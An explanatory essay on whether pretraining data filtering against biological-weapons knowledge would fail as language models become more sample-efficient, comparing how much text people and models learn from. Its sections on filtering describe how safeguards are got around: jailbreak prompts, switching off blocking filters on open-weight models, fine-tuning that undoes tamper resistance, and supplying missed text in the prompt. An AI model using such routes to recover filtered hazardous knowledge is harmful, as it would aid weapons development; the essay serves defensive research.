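# How much text AI models need compared with people, and whether efficient learners would defeat data filtering

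## What data filtering assumes about how models learn

A language model is a computer program that learns to produce text by training on a very large collection of text, called a corpus. Data filtering means removing documents or passages on a chosen subject from the corpus so that the model does not learn it. Developers have tried it mainly on knowledge that could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon.

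Data filtering assumes that a model needs a lot of text about a field to become competent in it, so removing most of that text is enough to prevent this. Today's models do need far more text than a person reads or hears while growing up. If later models needed amounts closer to what people need, and could learn a field from a single textbook, the little text that a filter misses might be enough for them to learn it.

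### How a language model learns from text

Models read text as tokens, short strings of characters that may be a whole word or part of one. OpenAI's rule of thumb is that a token of English text is about four characters, or three-quarters of a word.

A model's parameters are the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. Large models have billions of them, and they start out random. During pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, the model works through the corpus and at each point assigns a probability to every token that might come next. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the model would have given the token that actually follows a higher probability. The model learns grammar and facts because they help it predict the next token, without anyone writing them in.

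Researchers call the error in these predictions the loss, so a lower loss is better. For a single token, the loss is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose a sentence begins "She put the kettle on the" and continues with "stove". A model that gave "stove" a probability of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 on that token, and a model that gave it 0.01 has a loss of 4.6. A model's loss on a kind of text is its average loss over many tokens of such text that it has not seen before.

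Researchers can compute a model's loss on one subject at a time, which makes loss a convenient measure of what the model has learned about that subject. A model that has learned little medicine is bad at predicting which drug a medical article will name next, so its loss on such articles is high. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, used loss on medical articles as a proxy for medical ability. Because loss is only a proxy and their filtering method acts on it directly, they also tested their largest models on medical exam questions and consumer health queries.

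Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research on advanced AI. Developers then fine-tune the model, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Fine-tuning changes the model's parameters, but a prompt, the text a user submits to the finished model, does not. Users can also fine-tune an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download.

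Filtering concentrates on pretraining because models acquire most of their core knowledge there, from trillions of tokens, according to the evidence surveyed in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

### What a filter removes and what it misses

To stop a model from passing on dangerous knowledge, developers can also train it to refuse certain requests, run a second program that blocks suspicious questions and answers, or try to erase the knowledge after pretraining, which researchers call unlearning. But all of these methods start with a model that has already learned the material. Users find prompts that get around refusals, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can switch off the blocking program. According to *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), attempts to make open-weight models resist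 tampering have generally failed within several hundred steps of fine-tuning or fewer. A model that never trained on the material has no hidden knowledge for an attacker to recover.

O'Brien and colleagues built a filter for knowledge related to biological weapons. It has two stages:

- A blocklist. Another language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on sensitive biology. The filter searches the whole corpus for these terms, and about 92% of pretraining documents contain too few of them to need a closer look.
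- A classifier. This is a small model, trained on 198,184 labelled documents, that estimates how likely it is that a flagged document really concerns the unwanted subject. The filter discards documents that score above a set threshold.

The classifier stage used less than 1% of the computation used to train the main model, but the researchers skipped it for most of the corpus. There they removed everything the blocklist flagged, 8.42% of documents, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. When the models had to judge each possible answer without seeing the others, those trained on filtered data did no better than chance on questions about hazardous biology. Their general abilities did not visibly suffer.

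Results elsewhere have been weaker. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, scored every document with a classifier, filtered the data by those scores, and trained new models on what remained. Accuracy on a test of weapons-related knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing would give 25%. Filtering therefore removed a third of the model's margin over guessing, which was already small.

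A filter's recall is the share of unwanted material it catches, and its precision is the share of what it removes that was unwanted. Lowering the filter's threshold raises recall but reduces precision. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, put the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* at 98% recall and 44% precision, so more than half of what it flags is harmless.

Some unwanted material, the residue, is hard to keep out. Carefully labelling a whole corpus is too expensive, so developers rely on keywords and small classifiers, which miss passages whose meaning depends on context. Unwanted text also appears in documents that are mostly about something else. Rathi and Radford give the harmless example of GPT-2, a 2019 language model that was trained on English documents but learned some basic French from stray sentences in a few of them. They propose filtering individual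 tokens, either by letting the model read the flagged tokens without learning to predict them or by replacing them with a placeholder.

Even a very good filter can leave a lot of text behind. If one token in 10,000 of a hypothetical 10-trillion-token corpus belongs to the unwanted field, the corpus contains a billion such tokens. A filter that catches 98% of them leaves 20 million, the length of 100 textbooks at 200,000 tokens (150,000 words) each. Scattered scraps may well teach a model less than a textbook of the same length, but the amount left over explains why recall that sounds nearly perfect has not reassured everyone.

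### The textbook argument

The case against filtering has three steps and a conclusion. Its name comes from its extreme case, a model that masters a field from one book.

1. Filters always miss some text on the unwanted subject, and users can supply more.
2. Models need less and less text to learn a field.
3. At some point the text that the filter missed, or that a user supplied, is enough to learn the field.
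4. Filtering then fails.

Shilov and colleagues, who work on filtering, open their paper with the worry that as larger models become more sample-efficient, "even small amounts of mislabeled content could give rise to dangerous capabilities". They propose a training method that steers the dangerous knowledge into a reserved set of parameters, which the developer then sets to zero. They also cite evidence that a small amount of maliciously crafted text can influence a large model's behaviour, though planting a behaviour differs from teaching a model a field of knowledge.

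Rathi and Radford raise the same concern when they explain why accurate labels matter. Casper and colleagues, several of whom worked on *Deep Ignorance*, list it among the field's open problems, writing that it is "unclear whether larger and more sample-efficient models require increasingly extensive filtering". All three papers present premise 3 as a possibility rather than an established result.

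Premise 3 does not follow from the first two premises alone. Write *n* for the number of tokens that a model needs to learn the field, *U* for the number of tokens on that field in the unfiltered corpus, and *R* for the filter's recall. The residue is then (1 − *R*) × *U*, and it suffices only if

*n* ≤ (1 − *R*) × *U*.

Premise 2 is that *n* falls. But *n* could level off while still above the residue, and the residue can change too. In the invented corpus above, raising recall from 98% to 99.9% would cut the residue from 20 million tokens to one million, or five textbooks. A larger corpus would probably have a larger *U*, which would increase the residue. The formula also treats all tokens as equally instructive, which they surely are not.

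No filter limits the text that users supply. Someone with an open-weight model can fine-tune it on as much of the published literature as they can collect. A fall in *n* makes this cheaper, and may make it possible for people who could not have gathered or processed a large collection.

Casper and colleagues accept that enough fine-tuning on enough data will undo any model's safeguards, and that the practical aim is to make undoing them laborious enough. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) measure that effort by counting the tokens of medical text needed to bring a filtered model up to the level of an unfiltered one on medical articles. By this measure, a filter can lose its value gradually instead of failing at a single point.

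The textbook argument leaves out the possibility that a model might work out a forbidden field from permitted text on neighbouring subjects. Casper and colleagues count this as another open question, though *LittleLearner* (2026), a model trained only on primary-school material, stays weak at the mathematics of later grades.

### Three kinds of learning

Sample efficiency means how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. It differs from compute efficiency, which means how little computation the learner needs, because a training method can save computation and still use just as much text. People apply the term "sample efficiency" to three kinds of learning, each relevant to a different part of the textbook argument.

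**From-scratch efficiency** is the sample efficiency of a model that starts with random parameters. An everyday example is a baby learning its first language. This efficiency is relevant to premise 2, that models need less and less text. A developer who reaches the same loss with a tenth of the text has improved from-scratch efficiency, but that loss usually covers language in general. The improvement supports premise 2 only if it carries over to single fields such as virology.

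**Marginal efficiency** is the sample efficiency of an already trained model that is learning one more field. An experienced programmer learning a new programming language is a similar case. Marginal efficiency also bears on premise 2, but it bears most directly on premise 3, because a user who fine-tunes a filtered model on supplied text is teaching one more field to a model that already knows a great deal. The residue is a mixed case. The model meets it during pretraining, which starts from random parameters, but by the time it sees most of the residue it has already learned to read and has picked up much of the neighbouring science.

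**In-context learning** is the use of information or examples in the prompt, with no change to the model's parameters. It is like a cook making a dish well from a recipe but needing the recipe again next month. This kind of learning is relevant to the second half of premise 1, that users can supply text. It also makes premise 2 partly unnecessary, since a model that can already use a supplied page does not have to become more efficient to do so.

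Comparisons between people and machines often confuse marginal efficiency with from-scratch efficiency. A teenager learns to drive in a few dozen hours, while self-driving systems train on vast amounts of driving data. *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap*, a 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that this comparison sets a human's marginal efficiency against a machine's from-scratch efficiency, because the teenager already has almost two decades of experience of the physical world. According to the essay, the same kind of model can look very inefficient when it starts from nothing and very efficient when it builds on a strong base.

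The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, disagrees about the strong base. He argues that an educated person doesn't need 100 professors to learn a new programming language, whereas a pretrained model still needs hundreds of human experts to produce examples for each skill. But the two essays rely on different evidence. Patel's examples concern training that changes a model's parameters, often for practical skills such as polishing a document. The LessWrong essay relies heavily on in-context learning, such as a model correctly using an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once. Both essays could be right, and neither establishes how much a model would retain from training on a textbook.

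O'Brien and colleagues directly tested in-context learning in filtered models. They wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers and gave them to their models with and without the relevant abstract in the prompt. The filtered models and the unfiltered model all performed well when given the abstract. The questions were meant to be trivial for a reader who had the abstract but no training in biology, so the test measures the ability to find a fact in a text more than command of a subject. A model with a search tool could also fetch the text from the web without the user supplying it, although the researchers point out that a person could use the same tool without the model.

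## How much language people and models learn from

The textbook argument works only if models can learn a field from much less text than they use today. People are the usual evidence that this is possible, because a person learns to talk, read and eventually study virology after encountering far less language than a model trains on. By most counts of language alone, models train on tens or hundreds of thousands of times as much as a person encounters, but the difference disappears under some other ways of counting.

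### What a person hears and reads

Researchers estimate how many words a person meets between birth and adulthood by extrapolating from recorded samples, since no one has recorded them all. In *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models*, the Stanford psychologist Michael Frank (2023) took a million words a month as a rough upper limit on the speech a child hears, or about 200 million words by age 20. Reading two or three books a week adds about 10 million words a year, which could bring the total to 400 million. For children who hear little speech, Frank used 100,000 words a month, or about 30 million words by age 20 without any reading. He points out that even these children can learn the rules of a new board game at school.

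Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) made a similar estimate in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, for a competition in which entrants train models on child-sized corpora. They calculated that a child who hears 2 to 7 million words a year has heard 24 to 84 million by age 12, and they rounded up to 100 million. Their figure includes speech the child overhears. The amount of speech addressed to the child can vary tenfold or more between cultures and social groups. Estimates for infants are even less certain. *A pipeline for stochastic and controlled generation of realistic language input* cites a range from a few hours to several thousand hours of speech a year, depending on what one thinks an infant can learn from.

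Dwarkesh Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026) estimates that people hear and read about 200 million tokens by adulthood, based on 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day for 18 years, that rate gives 210 million words, or 280 million tokens. Patel's figure is a little low unless one allows for how much children sleep, but the difference hardly matters next to the trillions of tokens that models learn from. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) uses an older estimate of 350 million words for an average person of college age, which is also within Frank's range.

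### What a model trains on

The training corpora Frank could cite in his comparison were fairly small by present standards. OpenAI's GPT-3 had trained on half a trillion tokens and Google DeepMind's Chinchilla on about a trillion. He concluded that models receive between a thousand and a hundred thousand times as much language as people.

Corpora have grown since then. *Synthetic pretraining tracker*, a table of figures from developers' reports, lists 15.5 trillion tokens for Moonshot's Kimi K2 and 36 trillion for Alibaba's Qwen 3, both from 2025. DeepSeek's V4-Pro trained on 33 trillion, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The largest published figure in these comparisons is 40 trillion, for Meta's Llama 4 Scout. At the lower end, *Motif 3* (2026) reports 12.5 trillion for a model whose data run to March 2026, but its tokens can span several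 words, and other developers' methods would count the same text as more than 15 trillion. Token counts from different developers are therefore only roughly comparable. They may also include text that the model was trained on more than once.

Many companies keep the size of their corpora secret. Patel's range for the most advanced models, "10s to 100s of trillions", is an estimate, and its upper part lies beyond any of the published figures above. Dividing by his 200 million tokens for a person gives:

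- 10 trillion ÷ 200 million = 50,000
- 100 trillion ÷ 200 million = 500,000

Patel describes the difference as close to a millionfold, which is better treated as the upper end of the range. His figure for a person is 200 million tokens, so a millionfold difference would require a corpus of 200 trillion tokens, five times the largest published one. That corpus, Llama 4 Scout's 40 trillion tokens, is 200,000 times Patel's figure. It is a million times larger only when compared with the language received by Frank's 20-year-old who heard little speech and read nothing. A higher ratio would require comparing that person with a corpus larger than any of these.

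A ratio of totals is also an imperfect measure of sample efficiency, which concerns the data needed to reach the *same* performance. Large models have learned something about nearly every subject and many languages, which no person has. Developers keep adding text because it is available and still improves the model, so the amount they use doesn't show how much a model needs to be coherent. People may not even be better at the pretraining task. According to the online essay *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting*, GPT-2 already seemed to predict the next token better than people do.

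A comparison based on one ability gives a smaller number. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that two small models, after training on 300 billion tokens, could tell a grammatical sentence from a nearly identical ungrammatical one 74% and 81% of the time, where guessing would give about 50%. They had trained on about 2,300 times the 130 million tokens that a child encounters by age 13. Models can manage with less, since entrants in the BabyLM competition have done well on the same kind of test with 100 million words.

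Frank raised a different problem with testing, which is that psychologists usually give children simple tasks with plenty of help, while researchers give models hard tasks with little help. He expected fairer tests to still show some gap between people and models, because human adults pass most of the tests given to models despite having encountered only a tiny fraction as much text.

### What a word count leaves out

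The LessWrong essay *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* makes the fullest case that the gap is mostly an artefact of comparing unlike things. Its author, Samuel Knoche, thinks techniques already known from other areas of AI could close much of the rest by using more computation. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who writes about how the brain learns, disagreed in the comments. He believes the brain really is much more sample-efficient than today's algorithms. Patel anticipated several of the same objections.

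**Evolution.** A model starts with random parameters, but a newborn's brain already has regions connected to particular inputs and outputs, as Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei told Patel in a 2026 interview, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. Amodei suggested that pretraining lies somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and that some of the trillions of tokens therefore make up for what people inherit. Some psychologists also think infants are born with a basic understanding of objects, agents and events.

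Patel replies that the human genome is too small. He puts it at about 3 gigabytes, of which only 1–2% codes for proteins, while the largest models take up terabytes. (DNA has only four letters, so each needs just two bits, and the genome's 3 billion letters would fit into 0.75 gigabytes.) The genome could not contain anything like a trained model's parameters. Patel thinks evolution instead found good settings for the learning process and good goals for it to pursue, and that the learning still happens within a lifetime.

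This reply rules out inheriting a store of knowledge, but a small inheritance could still greatly reduce the data a learner needs if it guided learning well. Knoche's essay describes an experiment by Dubey and colleagues (2018) in which people played a simple video game with platforms, ladders and monsters. They normally finished in under two minutes, but took more than 20 when the researchers disguised the objects so that ladders and monsters couldn't be told apart by looking. The experiment shows how much the players' apparent quickness depended on what they already had when they started, though it can't separate what they were born with from what they had learned as children.

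Whether people learn quickly because of evolution matters little for data filtering. If people did evolve a good starting point for learning, a developer who found an equivalent one could still train a model on less text.

Children also see, hear and touch the things that people talk about. Patel estimates that this sensory input would add up to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If the total is 10 to 100 billion, the ratio of a model's training data to a person's falls to between 100 and 10,000.

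Knoche goes further by counting bits. The calculation covers only vision, up to age 12:

1. Each optic nerve has about a million fibres, and each fibre carries about 10 bits a second. The second eye sees mostly the same scene, so it adds only a fifth. Together they deliver 12 million bits a second.
2. A 12-year-old has been awake for about 200 million seconds and has therefore received about 2,400 trillion bits.
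3. A corpus of 40 trillion tokens, at about 4 bits of information per token, contains 160 trillion bits.

On this count the child has received 15 times *more* data than the model. But the bits are not equally useful, because most of what the eye sends to the brain in one second nearly repeats what it sent the second before. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* dismisses raw sensory bandwidth as meaningless for this reason. Byrnes adds that a fair count would also include the images that today's models train on.

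Blindness provides a more direct test. Byrnes recalls, but hasn't checked, that vision supplies over 99% of the brain's sensory data. If so, a child blind from birth receives less than a hundredth of the usual amount. Instead of fifteen times as much data as the model, the child gets about a seventh as much, yet blind people are just as intelligent as anyone else. Patel makes the same argument about blind and deaf people.

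The argument works well against counting bits, but less well against the idea that experience of the world makes language easier to learn, because a blind child still holds a cup while hearing the word "cup". Patel also says that deaf people who only sign and read take in far less than 200 million tokens of language. He gives no count, though, and someone who grows up among fluent signers is exposed to language all day.

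**Replay and imagination.** People go over conversations in their heads, and the brain replays some experiences on its own. *The Missing Half of Language Learning in Current Developmental Language Models* distinguishes this internal, or endogenous, language from the language a child receives from outside. If a person mentally repeated every sentence nine times, the total would rise from 200 million tokens to two billion, and the ratio would fall to between 5,000 and 50,000.

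Models can repeat their data too. The BabyLM organisers at first allowed any number of passes through the corpus, partly because people can revisit their memories. Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon (2026), in *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax*, object that the organisers never justified this, and that a model that reads 100 million words ten times has an advantage over a child who hears them once. *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition* makes a similar criticism. Byrnes thinks replaying memories adds little to the total amount of data people learn from, since they aren't taking in anything new while they do it.

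Knoche is more interested in imagination, by which he means practising inside a learned model of the world instead of in the world itself. EfficientZero V2, a game-playing program that works this way, beat the human score on 15 of 26 Atari games after about two hours' play of each. It did badly on some games that require long exploration with few rewards. Knoche thinks language models could gain a lot from something similar, although no one has yet built a general enough model of the world.

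Neither replay nor imagination changes the amount of text that has to exist. A learner that got ten times as much out of each page by going over it repeatedly would be the kind that premise 2 of the textbook argument describes.

**Choosing what to learn.** A model trains on whatever the developer supplies, while a child can ask a question or pick up a new toy. In theory, always choosing the most informative example could reduce the data a learner needs by enough to explain the whole gap between children and models. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* argues that children probably don't choose nearly that well. They watch the same video hundreds of times, and they seem to explore games and computers by pressing things more or less at random.

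Adults talk *with* children, often in short sentences about things that both can see, and they respond to what the child says. Frank lists this kind of teaching among his three main explanations for the gap between children and models, along with evolution and the senses. In *Baby Scale*, Feng, Tan and Frank (2026) looked for its effects by training models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose young children wore cameras at home. Dataset size mattered, but the models also did better when the transcripts had certain statistical and interactional features, broadly the ones that psychologists associate with good input for children.

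However, the models trained on real family conversation did not learn like children. On a grammar test where guessing scores 50%, one standard model averaged 55% after training on a single family's transcripts and 67% after training on all 2.8 million tokens. On a test of basic world knowledge, it stayed at chance. Low scores are not surprising, since a three-year-old may have heard ten times as many words as all the transcripts contain. Training on transcripts also leaves out much of what could make teaching effective, because nobody answers the model or notices its mistakes.

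### Children speed up

All of these ratios treat efficiency as a single number, but a child's efficiency seems to change quickly with age (Frank, 2026, *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*).

The study draws on word-by-word reports from the parents of 1,841 children between 8 and 36 months old, who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. Frank models a child's ability to learn words at age *t* as

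ability = baseline + *κ* × ln(*t* / *a*₀) + constant,

where *a*₀ is a fixed reference age. The chance that a child says a given word depends on this ability minus the difficulty of the word. If *κ* (kappa) is 1, every hour of language counts equally, so a child who has lived twice as long has twice the odds of saying the word. A higher *κ* means that later hours count for more. The estimates ranged from 10.6 to 13.3. At *κ* = 11, doubling the child's age multiplies the odds by about 2,000.

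Frank then trained small GPT-2-type models on between half a million and 24 million words of recorded speech from children and their families. The models' *κ* values clustered around 1, so their learning did not speed up. He suggests that children's learning speeds up partly because their memory and processing improve, and partly because they use words they already know to work out new ones. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" in one trip to the zoo.

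The result suggests where some of the human advantage comes from, but Frank's evidence is a statistical fit to parents' reports, not an experiment on the children. His models were also tiny and trained on about a millionth as much data as a current model. In-context learning, which may be the closest thing models have to picking up the word "ibex" at the zoo, typically appears only with far more data than a child receives.

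### Adding one skill

The ratios above all concern learning from scratch. The marginal gap matters more to someone teaching a filtered model one more field, but the evidence on that gap is patchier, and much of it concerns practical skills rather than knowledge.

Patel says a teenager needs about 20 hours of practice to learn to drive. Even counting the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, he says, this is at least a thousand to ten thousand times less data than Waymo and Tesla have needed.

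Mileages in Knoche's essay allow a rough check of Patel's range. Waymo's cars have driven about 200 million miles by themselves, and Tesla's customers have driven 10 billion with its supervised system. At an assumed 30 miles an hour, that makes about 7 million and 330 million hours. A person is awake for roughly 90,000 hours in sixteen years, so the driving time is about 70 times as long for Waymo and 3,600 times as long for Tesla. Patel's range therefore looks high for Waymo. These figures are rough because the companies may not train on every mile and also train on simulated driving.

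Some of the remaining difference may be due to hardware. The model that steers a Tesla has to fit into 16 gigabytes of memory in the car, and smaller models generally need more data to reach the same performance. (Making models larger has limits as a remedy. By Patel's estimate, even an infinitely large model would need only about ten times less data.)

Byrnes agrees that it is unfair to compare 30 hours of practice with a whole fleet's mileage. He argues that no existing algorithm could spend the equivalent of 18 years exploring virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one existed, he says, somebody would have used it, because that would have been far easier than what Waymo and Tesla did. Knoche is less sure, and gives a 60% chance that a much larger version of EfficientZero V2, with a few standard additions and about two years of varied driving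 experience, could learn to drive as well as a person. That model would need over a thousand times as much memory as Tesla's current computer has.

Patel's essay describes companies that hire experts to create training material on office work for AI developers. The tasks include turning old documents into polished Word files, drafting securities filings and writing market research. Patel counts hundreds of experts for each skill, who write sample answers, marking schemes and explanations of their reasoning. Models also get more practice. A student might do a textbook problem once or twice, whereas a common training method has the model attempt each problem hundreds or thousands of times.

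The model generates those attempts itself, so they require computation but no new text from people. The experts' examples, however, are new data. If models need so many of them, one textbook would probably not be enough to make a model competent at such work.

### Learning inside the prompt

Many of Patel's critics think he is looking at the wrong kind of learning. One reader in a thread on the forum Hacker News, *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), argued that human learning should be compared with in-context learning, where a model can work from a few examples or even one. The reader added that a model can learn a new programming language this way, within the limits of how well it handles long prompts. *Human-like Neural Nets by Catapulting* likewise finds that models are about as good as people at learning from small amounts of data in a like-for-like comparison.

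Amodei also sees in-context learning as part of the answer, and places it between a person's long-term and short-term learning. Patel asked him why, if models can learn so well on the fly, companies are paying to build practice environments that teach them to use particular programs such as Slack. Amodei, speaking only for Anthropic, said it aims to train on enough different tasks that the model generalises to new ones, as happened when developers moved from narrow collections of text to the wider internet. This explains why a developer would want variety, but not how many examples a model needs to learn a skill that it does not pick up by generalising from other tasks.

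With in-context learning, a model can learn some tasks, such as using an unfamiliar notation, from about as much additional text as a person needs. This works only after pretraining on trillions of tokens, and only while the material is in the prompt. For data filtering, a textbook supplied in the prompt is therefore a more immediate concern than text the filter missed, which is not in the prompt when the user asks a question.

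The table below shows how much the ratio depends on the counting method. Conversions between words and tokens assume three-quarters of a word per token, and a ratio above one means the model uses more data than a person.

| Way of counting | Person | Model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language by adulthood, at 2,000 words an hour | 200 million tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 50,000–500,000 |
| The same, with published corpora only | 200 million tokens | 12.5–40 trillion tokens | 63,000–200,000 |
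| Language by age 12, BabyLM's rounded figure | 133 million tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 75,000–750,000 |
| Language by age 20, keen reader | 530 million tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 19,000–190,000 |
| Language by age 20, little speech and no reading | 40 million tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 250,000–2.5 million |
| Two small models' training on a grammar test | 130 million tokens | 300 billion tokens | 2,300 |
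| All the senses by adulthood, as tokens | 10–100 billion tokens | 10–100 trillion tokens | 100–10,000 |
| Vision by age 12 against text, in bits | 2,400 trillion bits | 160 trillion bits | 0.07 |
| Driving, including 16 years of earlier experience | 90,000 hours | 7–330 million hours | 70–3,600 |
| Attempts at each practice problem | 1 or 2 | hundreds to thousands | hundreds to thousands |
| A new notation, explained in the prompt | one or a few examples | one or a few examples | about 1 |

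## How much data larger models and heavier training can save

A developer with plenty of computing power but little text can build a larger model or train a model harder on the text available. In small experiments, the best of these methods match ordinary training with roughly a fifth to a thirteenth of the text. That is a big saving for a developer running out of data, but it is far too small to close the gap with people, because today's models train on tens or hundreds of thousands of times as much language as a person encounters.

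### Building a larger model

Researchers predict a model's loss with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the results of many training runs. The best-known one comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and fitted this formula to the losses:

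*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*^α + *B*/*D*^β

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because the next word isn't always predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from the limited amount of text. The other numbers, including the exponents α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, come from the fit. People call this formula the Chinchilla law, after the model that Hoffmann and colleagues trained to test their conclusions.

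Adding parameters shrinks only the size term. This makes it possible to work out how much text an infinitely large model would save, starting from a model whose developer has divided a fixed computing budget between size and text in the best way:

1. Training takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, so with a fixed budget, a larger model has to train on less text. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) sets out the calculus. Loss is lowest where α × *A*/*N*^α = β × *B*/*D*^β.
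2. At that point the size term is β/α times the data term, so the two together come to (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β.
3. An infinitely large model has no size term. Its data term can therefore grow to fill the whole amount without raising the loss. If it trains on *D*′ tokens, then *B*/*D*′^β = (1 + β/α) × *B*/*D*^β.
4. Rearranging gives the saving: *D*/*D*′ = (1 + β/α)^(1/β).

With the published exponents, this is 1.82 to the power of 3.57, or about 8.5. Dwarkesh Patel's estimate of "a factor of ~10" in *The data black hole at the center of AI* is therefore slightly high but about right.

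Patel adds that different constants wouldn't change the nature of the result, and other fits support this. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues reconstructed 240 of the original training runs from a chart and refitted the law. Their exponents, 0.348 and 0.366, differed from the original ones because the original fitting program had stopped too early. The new exponents give a 7.1-fold saving, as do those in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), which come from a fit to another collection of web text.

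Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. With the constants from Besiroglu and colleagues, its size term is 0.082 and its data term is 0.075. An infinitely large model would have a size term of zero, so it could reach the same loss with about 190 billion tokens. That is still nearly a thousand times Patel's estimate of 200 million for a person.

Nobody can build an infinitely large model. Patel considers the suggestion that models would learn as efficiently as people if they were as large as the brain, which has about 100 trillion connections. He estimates that the largest current models have about 5 trillion parameters. By the same law, a model 20 times larger would need four to five times less text.

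The limit of 7 to 8.5 applies only to a model that starts from the best division of its computing budget between size and training text. Many developers train small models on far more text than this division calls for, because small models are cheaper to run. Some use about 2,000 tokens per parameter, compared with 20 in the Chinchilla recipe. At that ratio, a model with 7 billion parameters trains on 14 trillion tokens. According to the refitted law, an infinitely large model could match it with about 80 billion tokens, over 170 times less. So part of the gap between models and people exists because developers chose to use more text to reduce running costs. But even 80 billion tokens is 400 times what a person encounters.

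These calculations also extrapolate the law far beyond the training runs used to fit it. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) tested the Chinchilla law on models that used more computation than those in the fit, and found that its predictions of loss got worse as the gap in computation grew.

More importantly, *B* and β describe how one training method uses text, and a better method could change them. For example, *Attention Latent Feedback* (2026) describes a model that reuses its computation on each token when it processes the next one. An ordinary model of the same size needed 1.38 times as many tokens to reach the same loss. A formula fitted to ordinary models would not predict that saving. The bound therefore limits only what size alone can do under one training method.

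### Repeating the text

The Chinchilla law assumes that every token is new. A developer who has run out of text can make several passes, called epochs, through the same text. The usual rule of thumb, from *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, is that training for up to about four epochs is nearly as good as training on the same amount of new text.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more closely by training models of 23 to 361 million parameters on both repeated and new text. A token in the second epoch was worth 87–102% of a new one. The value then fell. Repeated tokens were worth half as much as new ones on average after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs for models trained on 300.

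Chai and Xiong predict that, with 500 million tokens of text, the lowest loss comes from training a model with only 164 million parameters for about 5.3 epochs. If the 4.3 extra epochs are worth half as much as new text, this is equivalent to a single pass through 3.2 times as much text. A larger model or more epochs would raise the loss, because the model would start to overfit, memorising its training text and getting worse at predicting anything else. Larger models overfit after fewer epochs. With a billion tokens of text, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion.

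Scarce text can be repeated more times when it is part of a larger mixture. Sedova, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints*, ran more than 2,000 training runs that mixed a small collection, such as 50 million tokens of German, with plentiful English web text. Models could make 15 to 20 passes through the small collection before repeating it did more harm than good. Larger models overfitted earlier but still reached a lower loss on the scarce text. Text that a filter misses is also a small part of a large corpus, but the English text in these experiments was never repeated, whereas a developer who repeats a whole corpus repeats everything in it.

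Repetition also shows a flaw in the form of the Chinchilla law. The law adds separate terms for model size and data, so it predicts that extra text will help a small model exactly as much as a large one. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of five sizes for many epochs on 100 to 400 million tokens and found that extra text helped large models more. This makes sense, since a very small model can't use everything in the text it already has.

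They proposed a replacement called SoftQ:

*L* = *E* + (*A*/*N*^ρ + *B*/*D*^(ρ/(1+α)))^(α/ρ)

In this formula, *D* counts only unique tokens. An exponent now applies to the whole bracket containing the size and data terms, so the benefit of more text depends on the size of the model. ρ (rho) controls how sharply the law moves from the regime where the model is too small to the one where there is too little text. By the fitted formula, going from 100 million to 400 million tokens lowers the loss of a 72-million-parameter model by 0.26 and that of a 1.4-billion-parameter model by 0.44.

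Xu and colleagues fitted both laws to the runs with up to 300 million tokens and used them to predict the losses at 400 million. The typical error was 0.006 for SoftQ and 0.031 for the Chinchilla law. SoftQ also fitted another team's results better. It predicts smaller gains from size than the Chinchilla law does once a large model has trained hard on a small corpus. By its estimate, an infinitely large model would need only about a fifth less text to match the 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 400 million tokens. But the experiments used tiny corpora, so they don't show what SoftQ would predict for trillions of tokens.

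### Training for data instead of computation

Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, asked how low the loss could go with unlimited computation but limited text. Their main experiments used 200 million tokens of web text, which is also Patel's estimate for a person.

They first tried the standard recipe. Making more passes over the data helped until the model overfitted. Making the model larger helped up to 600 million parameters, but a model with 1.4 billion did worse. The best loss was 3.75.

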